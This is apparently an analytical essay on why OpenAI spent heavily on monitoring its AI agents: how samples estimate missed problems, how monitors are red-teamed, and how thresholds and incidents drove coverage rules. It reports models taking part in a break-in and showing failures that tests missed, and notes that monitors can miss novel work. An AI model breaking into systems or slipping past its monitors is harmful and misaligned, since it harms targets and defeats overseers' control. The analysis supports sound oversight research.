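OpenAI could get a better estimate more cheaply by combining samples from several months, as long as neither the agents nor the probes had changed much. It could also sample more heavily among sessions that scored just below the threshold, where missed problems are probably most common. It would then have to weight each problem by the number of sessions that each reviewed session represents. If reviewers check one in ten of the sessions just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, a problem in the first group counts as 10 and a problem in the second as 1,000.

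Reviewers also make mistakes. If the model-based reviewer wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000, a sample of 9,000 would produce about nine false alarms alongside the one real problem, so someone has to confirm each finding before it goes into the estimate.

OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming. Researchers can include as many harmful cases as they like in these tests, so the tests measure detection of known problems much more precisely than a random sample can. The sample is drawn from what the agents are doing that month, so it can include new kinds of work that nobody thought to simulate. A monitor could do poorly on that work even if it did well on every recorded incident.

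The sample matters to the displacement hypothesis because it measures part of what the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can't observe. A manager who wants to reduce the 20% can still raise the probes' threshold, but the estimate of missed problems should then rise. That rise could take a year of samples to become noticeable, while the saving would appear in the next month's computing bill.

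### What secured the spending

In its August announcement, OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. That level is defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on the protections models need as they become more capable. A model at the Critical level could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it could not rule this out for Astra, but that Astra had not been involved in the incident.

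The Critical threshold and the break-in seem to have led to different parts of the system. After August 7, when OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which clearly follows from the threshold. The broader rule covers every model at least as capable as Sol. Sol had not triggered the Critical concern but had taken part in the break-in, so the break-in is the more likely reason for that rule.

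OpenAI had already begun to react to unexpected behavior by then. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared on July 20, the day before the disclosure. It describes how OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, then used those failures to build new tests. Some additional monitoring might therefore have come without the break-in, but probably more slowly and with less compute.

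OpenAI began spending on Safety Reasoner earlier, and for a different reason. Safety Reasoner is one of GPT-5's safeguards, some of which OpenAI turned on because of its precautionary biology rating for the reasoning model. OpenAI attributes the high share of compute to its practice of launching with strict policies and mentions no incident. A capability threshold set in advance seems to have led OpenAI to commit at least part of this money before anything had gone wrong.

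There is little sign that regulation played a part. The August announcement mentions no law, and Constantin reports that European rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI blames for most of the activity, because it was never on the market. Fear of future laws may have had some influence, particularly after a public incident involving the police, but nothing OpenAI has written about the monitoring supports this.

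Cost savings are the weakest explanation for OpenAI's spending on monitoring. A company spokesperson told The Register that OpenAI would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek. Because chips are scarce, monitoring also takes compute away from other projects. In an interview quoted by thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman described having "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

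OpenAI did have a commercial reason to build the system quickly. After the incident it stopped some research that let models run code or use tools, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tested its research environments and expanded monitoring. It acknowledges that the cost and delay were great. If the monitored work used $1 million of compute a day, monitoring would cost $200,000 a day, and a two-week pause that left the machines idle would cost $14 million, as much as 70 days of monitoring. In practice OpenAI could use many of the machines for other work, but it would lose time against its competitors. Once it had decided that certain work could not run without monitoring, the monitor was worth roughly as much as that work. Anthropic's classifiers gain value in the same way when a release has to wait for them.

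OpenAI's case therefore contradicts a strong form of the funding hypothesis, that a monitor must save or earn money to get a large budget. It fits a weaker form better. Before July, OpenAI limited its agent monitoring to the work it considered riskiest, and it extended coverage only after a public failure. Cost may have been one reason for the earlier limits, but OpenAI hasn't said so, and it switched off safeguards in the cyber tests to get accurate results.

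The coverage rule may protect monitoring spending better than the memory of the incident does. It applies to any model at least as capable as Sol, so as OpenAI's models improve, more of its work falls under the rule without anyone having to ask for more money. With a budget fixed in dollars, each new model would leave less monitoring per session. In August, eWeek questioned whether the next version of the Preparedness Framework would make these emergency measures permanent. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed monitoring among the company's regular safeguards, from training through customer use.
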